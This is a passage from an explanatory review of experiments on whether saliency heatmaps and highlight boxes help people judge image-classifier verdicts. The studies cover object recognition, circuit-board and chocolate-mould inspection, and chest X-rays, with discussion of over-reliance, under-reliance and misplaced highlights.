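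The evidence for this half of the pattern is limited. Müller bases this half on one experiment with doctors grading eye photographs and four experiments in which people learned from a classifier's correct predictions, but the review's table lists two of those four as tasks about the classifier.

The line between tasks about the image and tasks about the classifier is also blurred. Müller counts deciding whether part of a picture matches a given word as the first kind and deciding whether to accept a classifier's label as the second, but concedes that the two have the same structure. An inspector who clicks "approve" or "reject" is judging the board and the classifier's verdict at the same time, so we cannot tell from the review which half of the pattern applies on a production line.

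One exception to the pattern is that heatmaps did not help people understand why a classifier confuses two very similar categories, probably because the maps looked almost the same for right and wrong predictions. Müller concludes that heatmaps are useful when the location of the evidence is enough to identify it. This is true of a red patch on a loose battery beside the circuit board, but not of one on a solder joint that may be cracked.

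### How the comparison changes the result

Whether a heatmap appears to help depends heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose people who see a label, a score and a heatmap decide correctly 80% of the time. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time, unaided people are correct 70% of the time, people in a score-only condition 80%, and the classifier alone 85%. People with the heatmap then do 30 points better than guessing, 10 points better than unaided people, no better than people in the score-only condition, and 5 points worse than the classifier alone.

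The easiest baseline to beat in the studies Müller found was guessing, but even then, people with heatmaps did no better than chance in some conditions. Adding heatmaps to a confidence score, the number that expresses how sure the classifier is, improved performance in some studies, made no difference in others and occasionally worsened it. In one experiment with handwritten digits, people with heatmaps agreed more often with low-confidence predictions and less often with high-confidence ones, the opposite of well-calibrated trust.

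People with heatmaps usually did no better than the classifier alone. When they did better, the heatmap's content may not have been the reason, because people improved just as much without heatmaps or with deliberately uninformative ones.

Of the 68 studies, 25 compared ordinary heatmaps with extended versions or other explanations, such as similar pictures from the training set. The ordinary heatmaps did worse in 76% of them. But many of these studies came from researchers presenting a new method, and Müller notes that they often designed the comparison to bring out the method's advantages.

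### Everyday objects and dog breeds

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) included a score-only condition. The 320 online participants looked at a photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence score, and decided whether the label was correct. About half saw pictures from ImageNet, a public collection with 1,000 mostly everyday categories, and the rest saw dogs from 120 breeds.

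One group in each half saw nothing more. A second group also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM, and a third saw one from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small set of pixels that keeps the score for the label as high as possible. A fourth group saw a heatmap from an object detector that marks whatever stands out in a picture, without using any information about the classifier. The fifth saw the three training images of the predicted category that most resembled the photograph in the network's internal representation. Before each question, every participant read a short definition of the label and saw three typical examples.

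The researchers chose equal numbers of three kinds of image: correctly labelled photographs, wrongly labelled photographs and adversarial images. The adversarial images were photographs that they had altered so slightly that people would hardly notice, but enough to make the classifier mislabel them. These are the average shares of correct decisions:

| Shown with the label and score | Everyday categories | Dog breeds |
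|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Object detector's heatmap | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

For everyday categories, the Grad-CAM group did almost the same as the score-only group, but with about 32 people in each, the true difference could range from a 4-point loss to a 4-point gain. People shown similar images did better than the Grad-CAM group. For dogs, the Extremal Perturbation and similar-images groups both did significantly worse than the score-only group.

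Two thirds of the labels in this mixture were wrong, so a participant who rejected every label would have scored about 67%. All five dog groups scored lower because they accepted too many wrong labels. Nguyen and colleagues report that on the adversarial dog pictures, any added explanation tended to increase agreement with the classifier's mistakes. The heatmaps often covered a broad area of the dog's body without picking out a feature that distinguishes the breed, so they could show people who don't know the breeds that the label was based on the dog but gave them no reason to believe it.

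The heatmaps look better in a separate analysis that leaves out the adversarial images and weights the rest by how often each kind occurs in the full collection. For everyday categories, accepting every label above a fixed confidence score would have been right 80.8% of the time. People with only the score were right 84.8% of the time, and the best heatmap group was right 88.8% of the time.

Part of the gain from 84.8% to 88.8% may come from people being more willing to accept labels, right or wrong. Nguyen and colleagues found that participants with explanations did tend to accept more labels. Suppose people accept 80% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones without heatmaps, and 90% and 40% with them. If half of the labels are wrong, people decide correctly 75% of the time either way. If only a fifth are wrong, heatmaps raise the share of correct decisions from 78% to 84%, although people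 are no better at telling right labels from wrong ones.

The group that saw the object detector's heatmaps is an exception, because they rejected labels more often than the other groups and still beat the fixed cut-off by a similar margin. Their heatmaps contained no information about the classifier, so their advantage cannot have come from understanding how it reached its decision.

On the dog pictures, weighted in the same way, the fixed cut-off was right 81.1% of the time. People who saw only the score and people who saw heatmaps all did worse. Only the group that saw similar images did slightly better, at 82.9%. That group had done poorly in the mixture with adversarial images, so even the ranking of the explanations depends on how often the classifier is wrong and in what way.

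A small follow-up tested 11 machine-learning researchers on everyday categories. The five shown Grad-CAM maps got 68.0% right, and the six shown similar images instead got 76.7%. Knowing how Grad-CAM works did not seem to make its maps much more useful, although five people are too few for a precise estimate.

### Convincing heatmaps for wrong answers

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested four kinds of explanation, including Grad-CAM, in 19 experiments with 50 online workers each. They hid the classifier's labels so that the workers would have to rely on the explanation instead of recognising the object. The photographs came from ImageNet and a collection covering 200 bird species.

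In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its heatmap and rated how confident they were that it was correct. In another, they saw heatmaps for four possible labels and chose the one they thought belonged to the correct label. They also chose the one they thought belonged to the label that the classifier had picked. The table gives the results for Grad-CAM:

| | Birds, classifier right | Birds, classifier wrong | ImageNet, classifier right | ImageNet, classifier wrong |
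|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the single prediction | 72.4% | 67.2% | 70.8% | 55.2% |
| Found the correct label among four | 71.2% | 26.4% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| Found the classifier's label among four | 69.2% | 53.6% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

People accepted 72.4% of the correct bird predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. Giving correct and wrong predictions equal weight, their judgments were right 52.6% of the time, and guessing at random would give 50%. The corresponding figure for ImageNet is 57.8%. Kim and colleagues attribute people's acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to see new evidence as support for what one already assumes.

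Participants chose between four heatmaps, one for each candidate label, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. When the classifier had mislabelled a bird, they identified the heatmap for the label it had chosen in 53.6% of cases, but the heatmap for the correct label in only 26.4%. The heatmaps therefore gave some information about which label the classifier had chosen, which an operator already sees on the screen, but almost none about which label was correct.

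Müller's table of results records a benefit for these experiments because people did better than chance in some conditions. Kim and colleagues chose chance as the baseline because, with the label hidden, a group without heatmaps could only have guessed. The experiments can show that heatmaps for wrong predictions easily convince people, but they can't show whether a heatmap adds anything to a label and a score.

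*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects to parts of HIVE's question design. It argues that people give unreliable answers when asked to rate vague concepts on a fine scale, and that HIVE presents some explanations differently from how the model uses them. Most of this criticism concerns explanations that compare parts of an image with stored examples and hardly affects a choice between four Grad-CAM maps.

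Participants nevertheless valued the explanations. Kim and colleagues asked them how much more accurate a classifier without explanations would have to be before they would prefer it. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points for a high-risk use such as autonomous driving.

### Learning to predict the classifier

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) tested whether heatmaps help people predict how a classifier will label new images. Participants first studied example images with the classifier's predictions and heatmaps. They then predicted the classifier's labels for new images shown without heatmaps.

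According to Müller, the researchers gave this task in three experiments that required different kinds of understanding. In one, the classifier had a bias, and people who had studied heatmaps were better at predicting its mistakes. In another, the classifier could tell apart two very similar types of leaf, and the heatmaps helped people learn which features it used. In the third, the classifier often confused two similar species of fox, and the heatmaps did not help.

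The result fits the distinction between where a classifier's evidence is and what that evidence is. If a classifier relies on the background, or on one part of a leaf, a few heatmaps can show people where to look. If it relies on the fox's head whichever species it predicts, the heatmaps highlight the same place every time and do not reveal which features of the head decide the prediction. Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps became less useful as the features that separated the two categories grew more alike.

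They also gave some participants maps that mark visually striking areas without using the classifier. These participants predicted the classifier's labels less well than those who had seen no maps, so the real heatmaps did not help merely by highlighting something. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, the object detector's maps were about as good as the real ones. A person mainly needs to see the bus to decide whether a picture shows one, but predicting the classifier's label requires knowing what the classifier uses.

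### Estimating age from a photograph

In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked participants to estimate the age of a person in a photograph with the help of a model's prediction. Some participants also saw Integrated Gradients heatmaps, which did not significantly improve their estimates. Deliberately distorted heatmaps did not make the estimates worse, and participants using the model's predictions were no more accurate than the model alone.

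Müller suggests that the participants already knew where to look but not how to estimate age from wrinkles. A heatmap that marks the corner of an eye does not help with that estimate. The same may apply to inspection tasks that depend on degree, such as deciding whether a worn edge is still within tolerance. The inspector can usually see the edge, but judging how worn it is is difficult.

Distorted maps may have done no harm because the heatmaps were irrelevant to the judgement, so people could ignore a bad one as easily as a good one. A misplaced highlight could do much more harm in a task that depends on finding a small fault. Müller cites earlier research in which misleading visual cues reduced people's performance.

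### Differences from a production line

At least 62% of the studies in Müller's review used laypeople, and another 16% probably did too but gave no information about their participants. Only about 9% tested experts in the subject of the images. In 69% of the studies, the images came from general collections and almost anyone could classify them.

This leaves out the situation that matters most for inspection, in which a person can recognise a defect but may not notice it without help. A trained inspector may overlook a lifted pin among 50 components but recognise it at once when a patch of colour marks it. A layperson does not need a heatmap to judge the label "bus" for a photograph of a bus, and cannot judge the marked fur of a rare dog breed even if the heatmap is perfectly faithful.

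Müller's review contains no usable evidence on this kind of search. Müller excluded the available studies because they compared people who had both a classifier and heatmaps with people who had neither, so any benefit could have come from either one. Research on other visual aids suggests that correct highlights help people find targets, and that wrong ones make them miss real targets and report false ones. The weak results for image classification therefore do not rule out a benefit for inspectors who search for small faults.

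Working conditions also differ. Participants in one of HIVE's Grad-CAM experiments spent an average of 6.9 minutes on it, and wrong answers had no consequences. An inspector may use the same classifier for months, learn which of its patches are usually harmless, and be held responsible for a missed defect. These differences could make an inspector more careful or more complacent than an online worker, and the laboratory results do not show which.

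Participants also saw far more mistakes than an inspector normally would. In Nguyen and colleagues' main mixture, two of every three labels were wrong. An inspector on a line where the classifier is wrong once in 50 boards has less reason to stay alert and fewer chances to learn what a wrong label looks like.

The classifiers in these studies are now old. Nguyen and colleagues used a ResNet-34 that labelled 73% of ImageNet pictures correctly, and most of the reviewed studies used ResNets or the still older VGG and Inception networks. A better classifier makes fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be harder for people to recognise. If it no longer mislabels a bus as a building and only confuses similar defects, the cases where heatmaps have been most useful would disappear.

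### Automatic scores as a substitute for experiments

Testing people takes time, so researchers would like to use a computer test to predict which heatmaps will help people. Nguyen and colleagues examined three common scores that compare a heatmap with a box drawn by a person around the object. The pointing game checks whether the heatmap's highest point lies inside the box. Intersection over union measures how much the heatmap's highlighted area overlaps the box, and the third score counts a heatmap as correct if this overlap exceeds 50%.

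For each collection, they took 150 photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly and calculated how the scores correlated with the accuracy of people who saw those heatmaps. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 none. The highest correlation was 0.22, for overlap with Grad-CAM on everyday categories, so differences in overlap accounted for about 5% of the variation in accuracy (0.22² ≈ 0.05). For dogs, and for Extremal Perturbation on both collections, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

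All of these photographs had correct labels, so the correct decision was always to accept the label. The analysis shows that a well-placed heatmap did little to persuade people of a correct label, but it cannot show whether placement affects their ability to catch a wrong one. Kim and colleagues studied both correct and wrong predictions and found almost no correlation between how well a heatmap was placed and how confident people were in the prediction. In the experiments by Colin and colleagues, the heatmaps' scores for faithfulness to the model also did not match how much they helped people.

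In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2023) gave people and a network the same pieces of image to classify. They blacked out all but the most important 5% of each picture. They chose this 5% in four ways: from the eye movements of people classifying the picture, from outlines people had drawn around the relevant area, from Grad-CAM, and from XRAI, which combines Integrated Gradients with a division of the picture into regions.

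The pictures showed objects such as lighthouses, indoor scenes such as offices, and landscapes such as deserts. In the stricter of two experiments, 24 people read a word and then decided whether it matched the visible piece of a picture. When the word was wrong, it always named something similar, such as "windmill" for a piece of a lighthouse. The network, a ResNet-152, chose from 365 place categories, and the researchers counted it as right if the correct category was among its five most likely answers.

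| How the visible 5% was chosen | Objects: people's errors | Objects: network right | Landscapes: people's errors | Landscapes: network right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye movements | 4.0% | 35% | 12.9% | 5% |
| Drawn outlines | 4.2% | 80% | 10.4% | 15% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 30% | 15.0% | 15% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 50% | 19.4% | 0% |

Of the two heatmap methods, XRAI worked better for objects and Grad-CAM for landscapes, both for people and for the network, though the difference in people's errors for landscapes was too small to be reliable. Results for people and the network differed more on the pieces that people had chosen. For objects, participants found the pieces based on eye movements and those based on drawn outlines equally easy, but the network was right more than twice as often with the outlines. One possible reason is that the eye-movement pieces were scattered blobs, which people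 can mentally join up but which may be unnatural input for a network. The gap was even larger for indoor scenes, where the network never classified a picture correctly from 5% of it, while people's error rates were between 6% and 16%.

A computer test that feeds the marked region back into the classifier, as the insertion test does, could therefore reject a map that people read easily. The network was tested on only 20 pictures of each type, so small differences in the table mean little, but the gap between 35% and 80% is nine pictures out of 20.

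Similarity to the regions that people choose was no better as a guide. In an earlier study, Müller and colleagues had found that heatmaps resembled human choices most closely for objects and least for landscapes. Yet participants made more than three times as many errors with Grad-CAM's pieces of objects as with human-made ones. They did not do reliably worse with its pieces of landscapes, since almost any piece of sand is enough to identify a desert. For objects, Grad-CAM often marked the lower part of a lighthouse or windmill and left out the top, which distinguishes the two.

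## Inspection experiments with chocolate moulds and circuit boards

Few laboratory experiments have tested whether heatmaps help people find faults they would recognise but might overlook. Senoner and colleagues tested this with circuit boards at Siemens, where workers with heatmaps caught more defects and raised fewer false alarms. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) tested it with moulds of chocolate bars. People missed far fewer faults when a highlight marked the fault, but many more when it marked an intact bar.

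### The experiment at the Siemens factory

In the summer of 2021, Senoner and colleagues recruited all 56 available workers on one shift in Zug. The workers were manufacturing employees, quality engineers and team leaders who knew the products. The researchers randomly assigned 28 to a score-only group and 28 to a heatmap group. After exclusions, 22 remained in the score-only group and 26 in the heatmap group. These 48 workers had an average of 13.8 years of work experience. Both groups inspected the same 200 boards in random order, and the heatmap group also saw an anomaly map laid over each board.

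The algorithm had learned from 200 other photographs, all of good boards. It measures how closely a new photograph resembles these and converts the result into the score, as Senoner and colleagues explain in the preprint's supplement. The heatmap comes from the same kind of comparison.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | Algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
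| Defective boards caught | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Correct verdicts followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | – |
| Wrong verdicts overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | – |
| Typical time per board | 5.0 seconds | 4.9 seconds | – |

The heatmap group's balanced accuracy was 7.7 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0), and the share of defective boards it caught was 11.0 points higher (interval 3.6 to 18.4). Nineteen of the 26 workers with heatmaps had a higher balanced accuracy than the algorithm alone.

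### Following correct verdicts

A typical score-only worker missed 18% of the 28 defective boards, or about 5. With a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, this worker passed 2 × 88.6 − 82.0 = 95.2% of the 172 good boards and rejected about 8, making about 13 errors in total. A typical worker with heatmaps missed 2 defective boards and rejected fewer than one good board, making about 3 errors in total.

The algorithm alone missed 2 of the 28 defective boards and flagged 3 of the 172 good ones, which makes 5 errors. Score-only workers would therefore have done better to copy the algorithm's verdict on every board. They made most of their errors by overruling it when it was right:

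| Errors per worker | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Overruling one of the 195 correct verdicts | 12.7 | 2.7 |
| Accepting one of the 5 wrong verdicts | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Workers with heatmaps each made about ten and a half fewer errors, ten of which they avoided by following correct verdicts more often. The main effect at Siemens was therefore a large drop in underreliance. This makes sense for a search task, because a worker who sees a score of 62 but cannot find the fault within a few seconds may decide that the algorithm is mistaken, while a worker with a heatmap knows where to look.

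### Only five wrong verdicts

Overreliance fell as well, but the evidence for this comes from only five photographs of boards that the algorithm misclassified. The 22 workers who saw only scores made 110 decisions about these boards, overruling the algorithm in 95 (the 86.4% in the table) and accepting its error in 15. The 26 workers with heatmaps made 130 such decisions, overruling it in 126 (96.9%) and accepting its error in 4.

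A statistical test on these figures can show that other workers would probably respond similarly to the same five boards, but not how they would respond to other wrong verdicts. For example, if one of the three false alarms came from an obvious reflection, the heatmap would have made that verdict unusually easy to overrule. The hypotheses that the researchers registered in advance covered overall performance, its variation between workers and whether workers followed correct verdicts, but not whether they overruled wrong ones.

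Workers with heatmaps did surprisingly well on the two defects that the algorithm missed, where a heatmap should help least. They accepted only 4 wrong verdicts of any kind, so they caught these defects in at least 48 of 52 decisions. Workers who saw only the score caught them in at least 29 of 44. The heatmaps may have shown a weak patch on these boards, or the defects may have been easy for a person to see. Two boards are too few to tell which.

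Even with heatmaps, workers missed defects that the algorithm had caught. The heatmap group missed 51 defective boards in total, and at most 4 of these misses were on boards that the algorithm had passed. In at least 47 cases, then, a worker approved a board despite a low score and a heatmap. The defect may have been hard to recognise, or the heatmap may have marked the wrong place. Senoner and colleagues do not give results for individual boards, which would help to tell these explanations apart.

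### Defect rate, exclusions and commercial interests

In the experiment, 14% of the boards were defective, more than the workers would normally see. Senoner and colleagues argue that this probably mattered little because both groups saw the same boards. That makes the comparison between the groups fair, but the benefit could differ on a line with fewer defects.

If only 1% of boards were defective and the algorithm kept the same error rates, then out of 10,000 boards it would flag 93 of the 100 defective ones and about 173 of the 9,900 good ones. Only 35% of the flagged boards would have a defect, compared with 90% (26 of 29) in the experiment. Workers who repeatedly checked red patches and found nothing might start to ignore them.

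The researchers excluded eight workers under rules they had set in advance. Six ran out of time, five of them in the score-only group. Another score-only worker approved every board, and one worker with heatmaps performed far worse than the rest of that group. If all eight are included, the heatmap group's advantage is 8.1 points in balanced accuracy and 11.6 points in defects caught, so the exclusions did not create the main result. But if only the very poor performer is added back, the advantage in defects caught falls to 8.6 points and is no longer statistically significant.

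The comparison of speeds also excludes the workers who were too slow to finish, most of whom had no heatmap. The heatmaps may therefore have saved some workers time, even though the average time per board was almost the same in both groups.

Senoner and colleagues compared the groups using one-sided tests, which test for a difference only in the expected direction. When the difference goes that way, the p-value is half that of a two-sided test. The reported p-value for overruling wrong verdicts, 0.007, would be 0.014 in a two-sided test, still below the conventional limit of 0.05. The confidence intervals for the main results are two-sided and exclude zero.

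The factory experiment had no group without the algorithm, because the researchers wanted as many people as possible in the two groups that mattered most to them. It therefore cannot show whether the score alone helped or distracted the workers. The comparison between score-only and heatmap workers does not require such a group.

Senoner, the head of EthonAI, ran the factory experiment with Bernhard Kratzwald, and the published article lists EthonAI as a present address. The preprint's statement of interests does not mention the company. In it, the researchers write that their funders had no control over the research, and Torbjørn Netland reports funding from Siemens but no competing interest. The team registered its hypotheses and exclusion rules in advance, which left less room to choose favourable results, but a replication by an independent group would be more convincing.

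### The same boards with online workers

Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They paid participants $5, plus a bonus of up to $3 for finding defects. This time they included a group that saw only the photographs. The final sample had 430 people.

| | Photographs only | With score | With score and heatmap |
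|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 72.4% | 81.4% | 87.6% |
| Defective boards caught | 53.6% | 66.4% | 77.7% |
| Correct verdicts followed | – | 92.9% | 95.2% |
| Wrong verdicts overruled | – | 65.8% | 79.1% |

The score helped these participants, and the heatmap helped them further. People therefore do not need experience with circuit boards to benefit from the heatmap, probably because anyone can compare a marked spot with the reference photograph. But the online workers still did worse than the algorithm alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. Even with a heatmap, they missed more than a fifth of the defective boards, although the algorithm had flagged 26 of the 28.

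The replication involved many more people than the factory experiment, but it used the same photographs and therefore the same five wrong verdicts. It makes the result for those boards more certain but tests no new kinds of error. Half of the 861 people who started dropped out or failed to meet the researchers' criteria. When the researchers added back those who were too slow, approved everything or performed extremely badly, the heatmap's advantage in balanced accuracy stayed at about 6 points.

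### Radiologists looking for lung lesions

In early 2024, Senoner and colleagues ran a similar online experiment with a final sample of 113 radiologists in the United States, who had an average of 13.5 years' experience. The radiologists had 35 minutes to examine 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed at least one lung lesion (an abnormal area such as a nodule), and decide whether each X-ray showed one. All of them could enlarge the image and saw a score from a DenseNet121 network, where a value below 90 indicated a possible lesion. Fifty-two were randomly assigned to also see a Grad-CAM heatmap beside the X-ray, while the other 61 saw only the score.

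| | Score only | Score and heatmap | Algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| X-rays with a lesion caught | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| X-rays without a lesion passed | 67.8% | 77.2% | 93.0% |
| Correct verdicts followed | 72.4% | 82.1% | – |
| Wrong verdicts overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% | – |

Balanced accuracy, in the third row, is calculated from the first two rows. Heatmaps raised it by 4.7 points (confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3), entirely by reducing false alarms. A typical radiologist wrongly reported a lesion in about 14 of the 43 healthy X-rays without heatmaps and in about 10 with them. The share of lesions caught did not change, and neither did the time per image, which was between 10 and 11 seconds.

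Both groups caught far more lesions than the algorithm did, but they also raised many more false alarms. Senoner and colleagues attribute this to caution about missing a lesion.

The results for wrong verdicts went in the opposite direction from those at Siemens. Radiologists with heatmaps accepted 49.2% of the algorithm's wrong verdicts, compared with 42.3% for those without. This comparison again rests on very few images, because the algorithm was wrong about only five X-rays, missing a lesion in two and raising a false alarm in three. Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for it. But the overall pattern resembles an increase in agreement with the algorithm, whether it is right or wrong. More agreement improved average performance because 45 of the 50 verdicts were correct.

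One likely reason for the difference is that a patch on a circuit board is easier to check. The worker can compare the marked connector with the same connector on the reference photograph, and any difference is likely to be a fault. A radiologist has no such reference, because healthy chests vary a great deal between patients. A red patch over an ambiguous shadow may make the shadow look more suspicious without helping the radiologist determine whether it is abnormal. The type of map also differed, with attribution maps for the X-rays and anomaly maps for the boards.

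### Chocolate moulds and deliberate errors

Müller and colleagues simulated the system so that they could choose when and how it was wrong. They could not have controlled the errors of a real algorithm, and the Siemens algorithm made only five. They ran two experiments, each with 30 people from a university participant pool who were about 25 years old on average.

Participants first read a verdict, either "chocolate is faulty" or "chocolate is okay". They then saw a photograph of a mould with 81 chocolate bars in three rows and had five seconds to decide whether it contained a fault. One block of trials gave them only the verdict, making it a score-only condition. In the other, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the verdict was "faulty". A box is simpler than a heatmap because it has a sharp edge and no gradations of colour, but like a heatmap, it tells people where to look.

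The researchers placed the boxes by hand to create five situations. In two of them, the system detected a real fault, and the box either marked it correctly or appeared on an intact bar some distance away (a misplaced highlight). In the other three, the system missed a fault, correctly passed a good mould, or raised a false alarm with a box on an intact bar. Each participant completed both blocks. The trials in the two blocks were matched and differed only in whether a box was visible.

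The first experiment used six kinds of fault, from air bubbles to hairs. Some were so easy to see that nobody needed help. For the second, Müller and colleagues kept only fractures, the hardest kind, and made the lighting uniform. These are the error rates in the second experiment:

| Situation | Share of trials | Errors with verdict only | Errors with verdict and box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault present, correctly marked | 46.7% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
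| Fault present, misplaced highlight | 10.0% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Fault present, verdict "okay" | 10.0% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| No fault, verdict "okay" | 23.3% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| No fault, verdict "faulty" | 10.0% | 9.5% | 6.7% |

Correctly placed boxes almost eliminated errors and cut the average decision time from 3.2 to 1.2 seconds, while misplaced boxes nearly doubled the errors. The other differences in error rates were not statistically significant. The first experiment had the same pattern, but the effects were smaller. Errors fell from 19.3% to 5.0% with correct boxes and rose from 17.2% to 27.4% with misplaced ones.

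In the trials with a misplaced highlight, the system's verdict was correct, and participants missed faults because they overruled it, an error called underreliance. They did so about as often as they missed faults when the system wrongly told them that the chocolate was okay, so the misplaced highlight cancelled out the benefit of the correct verdict.

### Where people looked

Müller and colleagues recorded eye movements to find out how this happened. In the second experiment, participants with misplaced boxes searched the rest of the mould for an average of 1.6 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds when they had only the verdict. They looked at the fault in 53.6% of trials with misplaced boxes and 74.9% with only the verdict. Their total decision time hardly changed because they spent part of it examining the empty box, so measuring decision times alone would have missed the change in how they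 searched.

The participants seem to have checked the box, found an intact bar, and concluded that the whole mould was good. They did the same in the trials with false alarms, where boxes cut the time they spent on the rest of the mould from 3.9 to 2.1 seconds. Their conclusion was correct in those trials, so the boxes made people faster without making them less accurate.

A participant who sees an intact bar inside a red box cannot tell these two situations apart without searching further. They were equally common in this experiment, with 15 trials of each in a block, so a box with no defect in it meant a good mould only half the time. The participants did not know this, as the instructions did not include how often or in what ways the system was wrong. Participants may also not have realised that a correct verdict can come with a misplaced mark.

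The short search may also have been a reasonable way to save effort. Müller and colleagues compare the task with a classifier that labels a picture "dog" but highlights the grass. Nobody would conclude that the picture shows no dog, because the dog is easy to see. Searching 80 other chocolate bars for a small fracture takes much more work, so people may rely on the evidence in the box instead.

A few participants barely searched beyond the box, a few searched extensively, and most fell somewhere in between. The average therefore does not describe a strategy that everyone used.

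### Earlier research on visual cues

Misplaced highlights caused similar problems long before attribution maps existed. Psychologists distinguish an indirect cue, which signals that a target is present, from a direct cue, which marks its location. Müller and colleagues review about thirty years of experiments in which direct cues helped people find marked targets but made them overlook targets elsewhere. The second effect is called attentional tunnelling.

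In a 2004 mammography study, marks on healthy tissue led readers to conclude that a patient had no cancer, although there was a tumour elsewhere in the image. Other researchers found similar effects in surgery, luggage screening and the search for military targets in photographs of terrain.

According to this research, the features that make a cue useful also make its errors more harmful. People search less when a cue is usually reliable, so they are more likely to miss the fault when it is wrong. They also depend on cues more when the task is hard. This fits the results of the two chocolate experiments, in which cues both helped and harmed performance more in the harder task. The shape of the mark can also matter. In one study of X-rays, complete circles around suspicious areas helped people find tumours inside them more than dashed circles did, but people missed more of the tumours outside.

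Earlier studies often found that false alarms did the most harm, but they did none in the chocolate experiments. Müller and colleagues think this is because their moulds contained nothing that resembled a fault. Each bar was either intact or visibly fractured, so people could tell which by looking inside the box. In luggage or on an X-ray, the marked object may be ambiguous, and people can come to believe it is dangerous because it is marked. That would also explain why radiologists with heatmaps accepted more wrong verdicts while the Siemens workers accepted fewer.

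Tunnelling can also occur when a mould has several faults. In another study by the same group, the highlights marked some faults but not others, and a small number of participants stopped looking once they had seen a marked one. This matters a great deal if the inspector has to record every fault for repair, but less if one fault is enough to reject the product.

### How an average gain hides a local loss

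Over all trials in the second chocolate experiment, boxes reduced the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5%. A plant manager who saw only these figures would have no reason to suspect a problem. Weighting each error rate in the table by its share of trials shows where they come from:

verdict only: 0.467 × 32.7 + 0.1 × 29.3 + 0.1 × 43.1 + 0.233 × 2.8 + 0.1 × 9.5 = 24.1%

verdict and box: 0.467 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 54.1 + 0.1 × 50.9 + 0.233 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 6.7 = 12.6%

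The results differ slightly from the published ones, probably because Müller and colleagues left out decisions that took longer than five seconds. Correctly placed boxes reduce the overall error rate by 14.4 percentage points, and misplaced boxes raise it by 2.5. The reduction is much larger than the increase because the experiment had almost five times as many correct boxes as misplaced ones. If all five situations had equal weight, the benefit would nearly disappear, with error rates of 23.5% without boxes and 23.2% with them.

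An engineer can use the same calculation to estimate how many misplaced highlights a system can have before they outweigh the benefit. Suppose the system still flags 85 of every 100 faulty moulds, but a different number of the boxes are misplaced. If people's error rate in each situation stays fixed, the overall results are as follows:

| Misplaced boxes among flagged faulty moulds | Errors with verdict only | Errors with verdict and box |
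|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 7.4% |
| 18% (as in the experiment) | 24.1% | 12.6% |
| 35% | 23.8% | 17.8% |
| 53% | 23.4% | 23.0% |
| 71% | 23.1% | 28.2% |

On this assumption, boxes reduce errors overall until about 54% of them are misplaced. The assumption is unlikely to hold exactly. People who often find an empty box would probably learn to search the rest of the mould, which would reduce the harm. If empty boxes were very rare, people might stop searching it altogether, and a misplaced box would then be more dangerous than the experiment suggests.

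The break-even point also doesn't distinguish between kinds of fault. Suppose a system marks scratches correctly but tends to highlight a harmless reflection when the real fault is a cracked joint. Its heatmaps would help inspectors find scratches but make them miss more cracked joints. Even if total errors fell, the plant would deliver more boards with cracked joints. An engineer has to compare results for each kind of fault, with and without the heatmap, to discover this.

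### Why both sets of results can be right

In both the Siemens and chocolate experiments, correct highlights helped workers find defects that they often missed when they knew something was wrong but not where. Score-only workers at Siemens approved at least 17% of the defective boards that the algorithm had flagged, while workers with heatmaps approved about 7%. For correctly marked chocolate, the figures were 32.7% and 1.9%.

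The studies differ mainly in how many misplaced highlights they contained. Müller and colleagues put one on 15 of every 85 flagged faulty moulds. The number at Siemens is unknown, but it was probably lower, because the algorithm computed its anomaly maps and scores from the same kind of comparison with good boards. Attribution maps are more likely to misplace highlights, because the method that draws the map can fail even when the classifier used the right evidence. The Siemens result therefore does not show that adding Grad-CAM to an existing classifier would help inspectors as much.

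The systems also differed in reliability. The verdict was right for 97.5% of the boards at Siemens and in 80% of the chocolate trials. Both the verdict and the box were right in only 70% of the chocolate trials. Müller and colleagues were surprised by the overall benefit, because an earlier review had suggested that automated aids tend to lose their value below a reliability of about 70%.

Working conditions may also have contributed. The Siemens workers had a reference photograph beside every board and about ten seconds to decide, and typically used five. Participants in the second chocolate experiment had five seconds and no reference. A Siemens worker who found an intact connector under a red patch may therefore have had time to check the rest of the board. The chocolate participants were not experienced inspectors, but expertise is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the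 online workers also benefited from the Siemens heatmaps.

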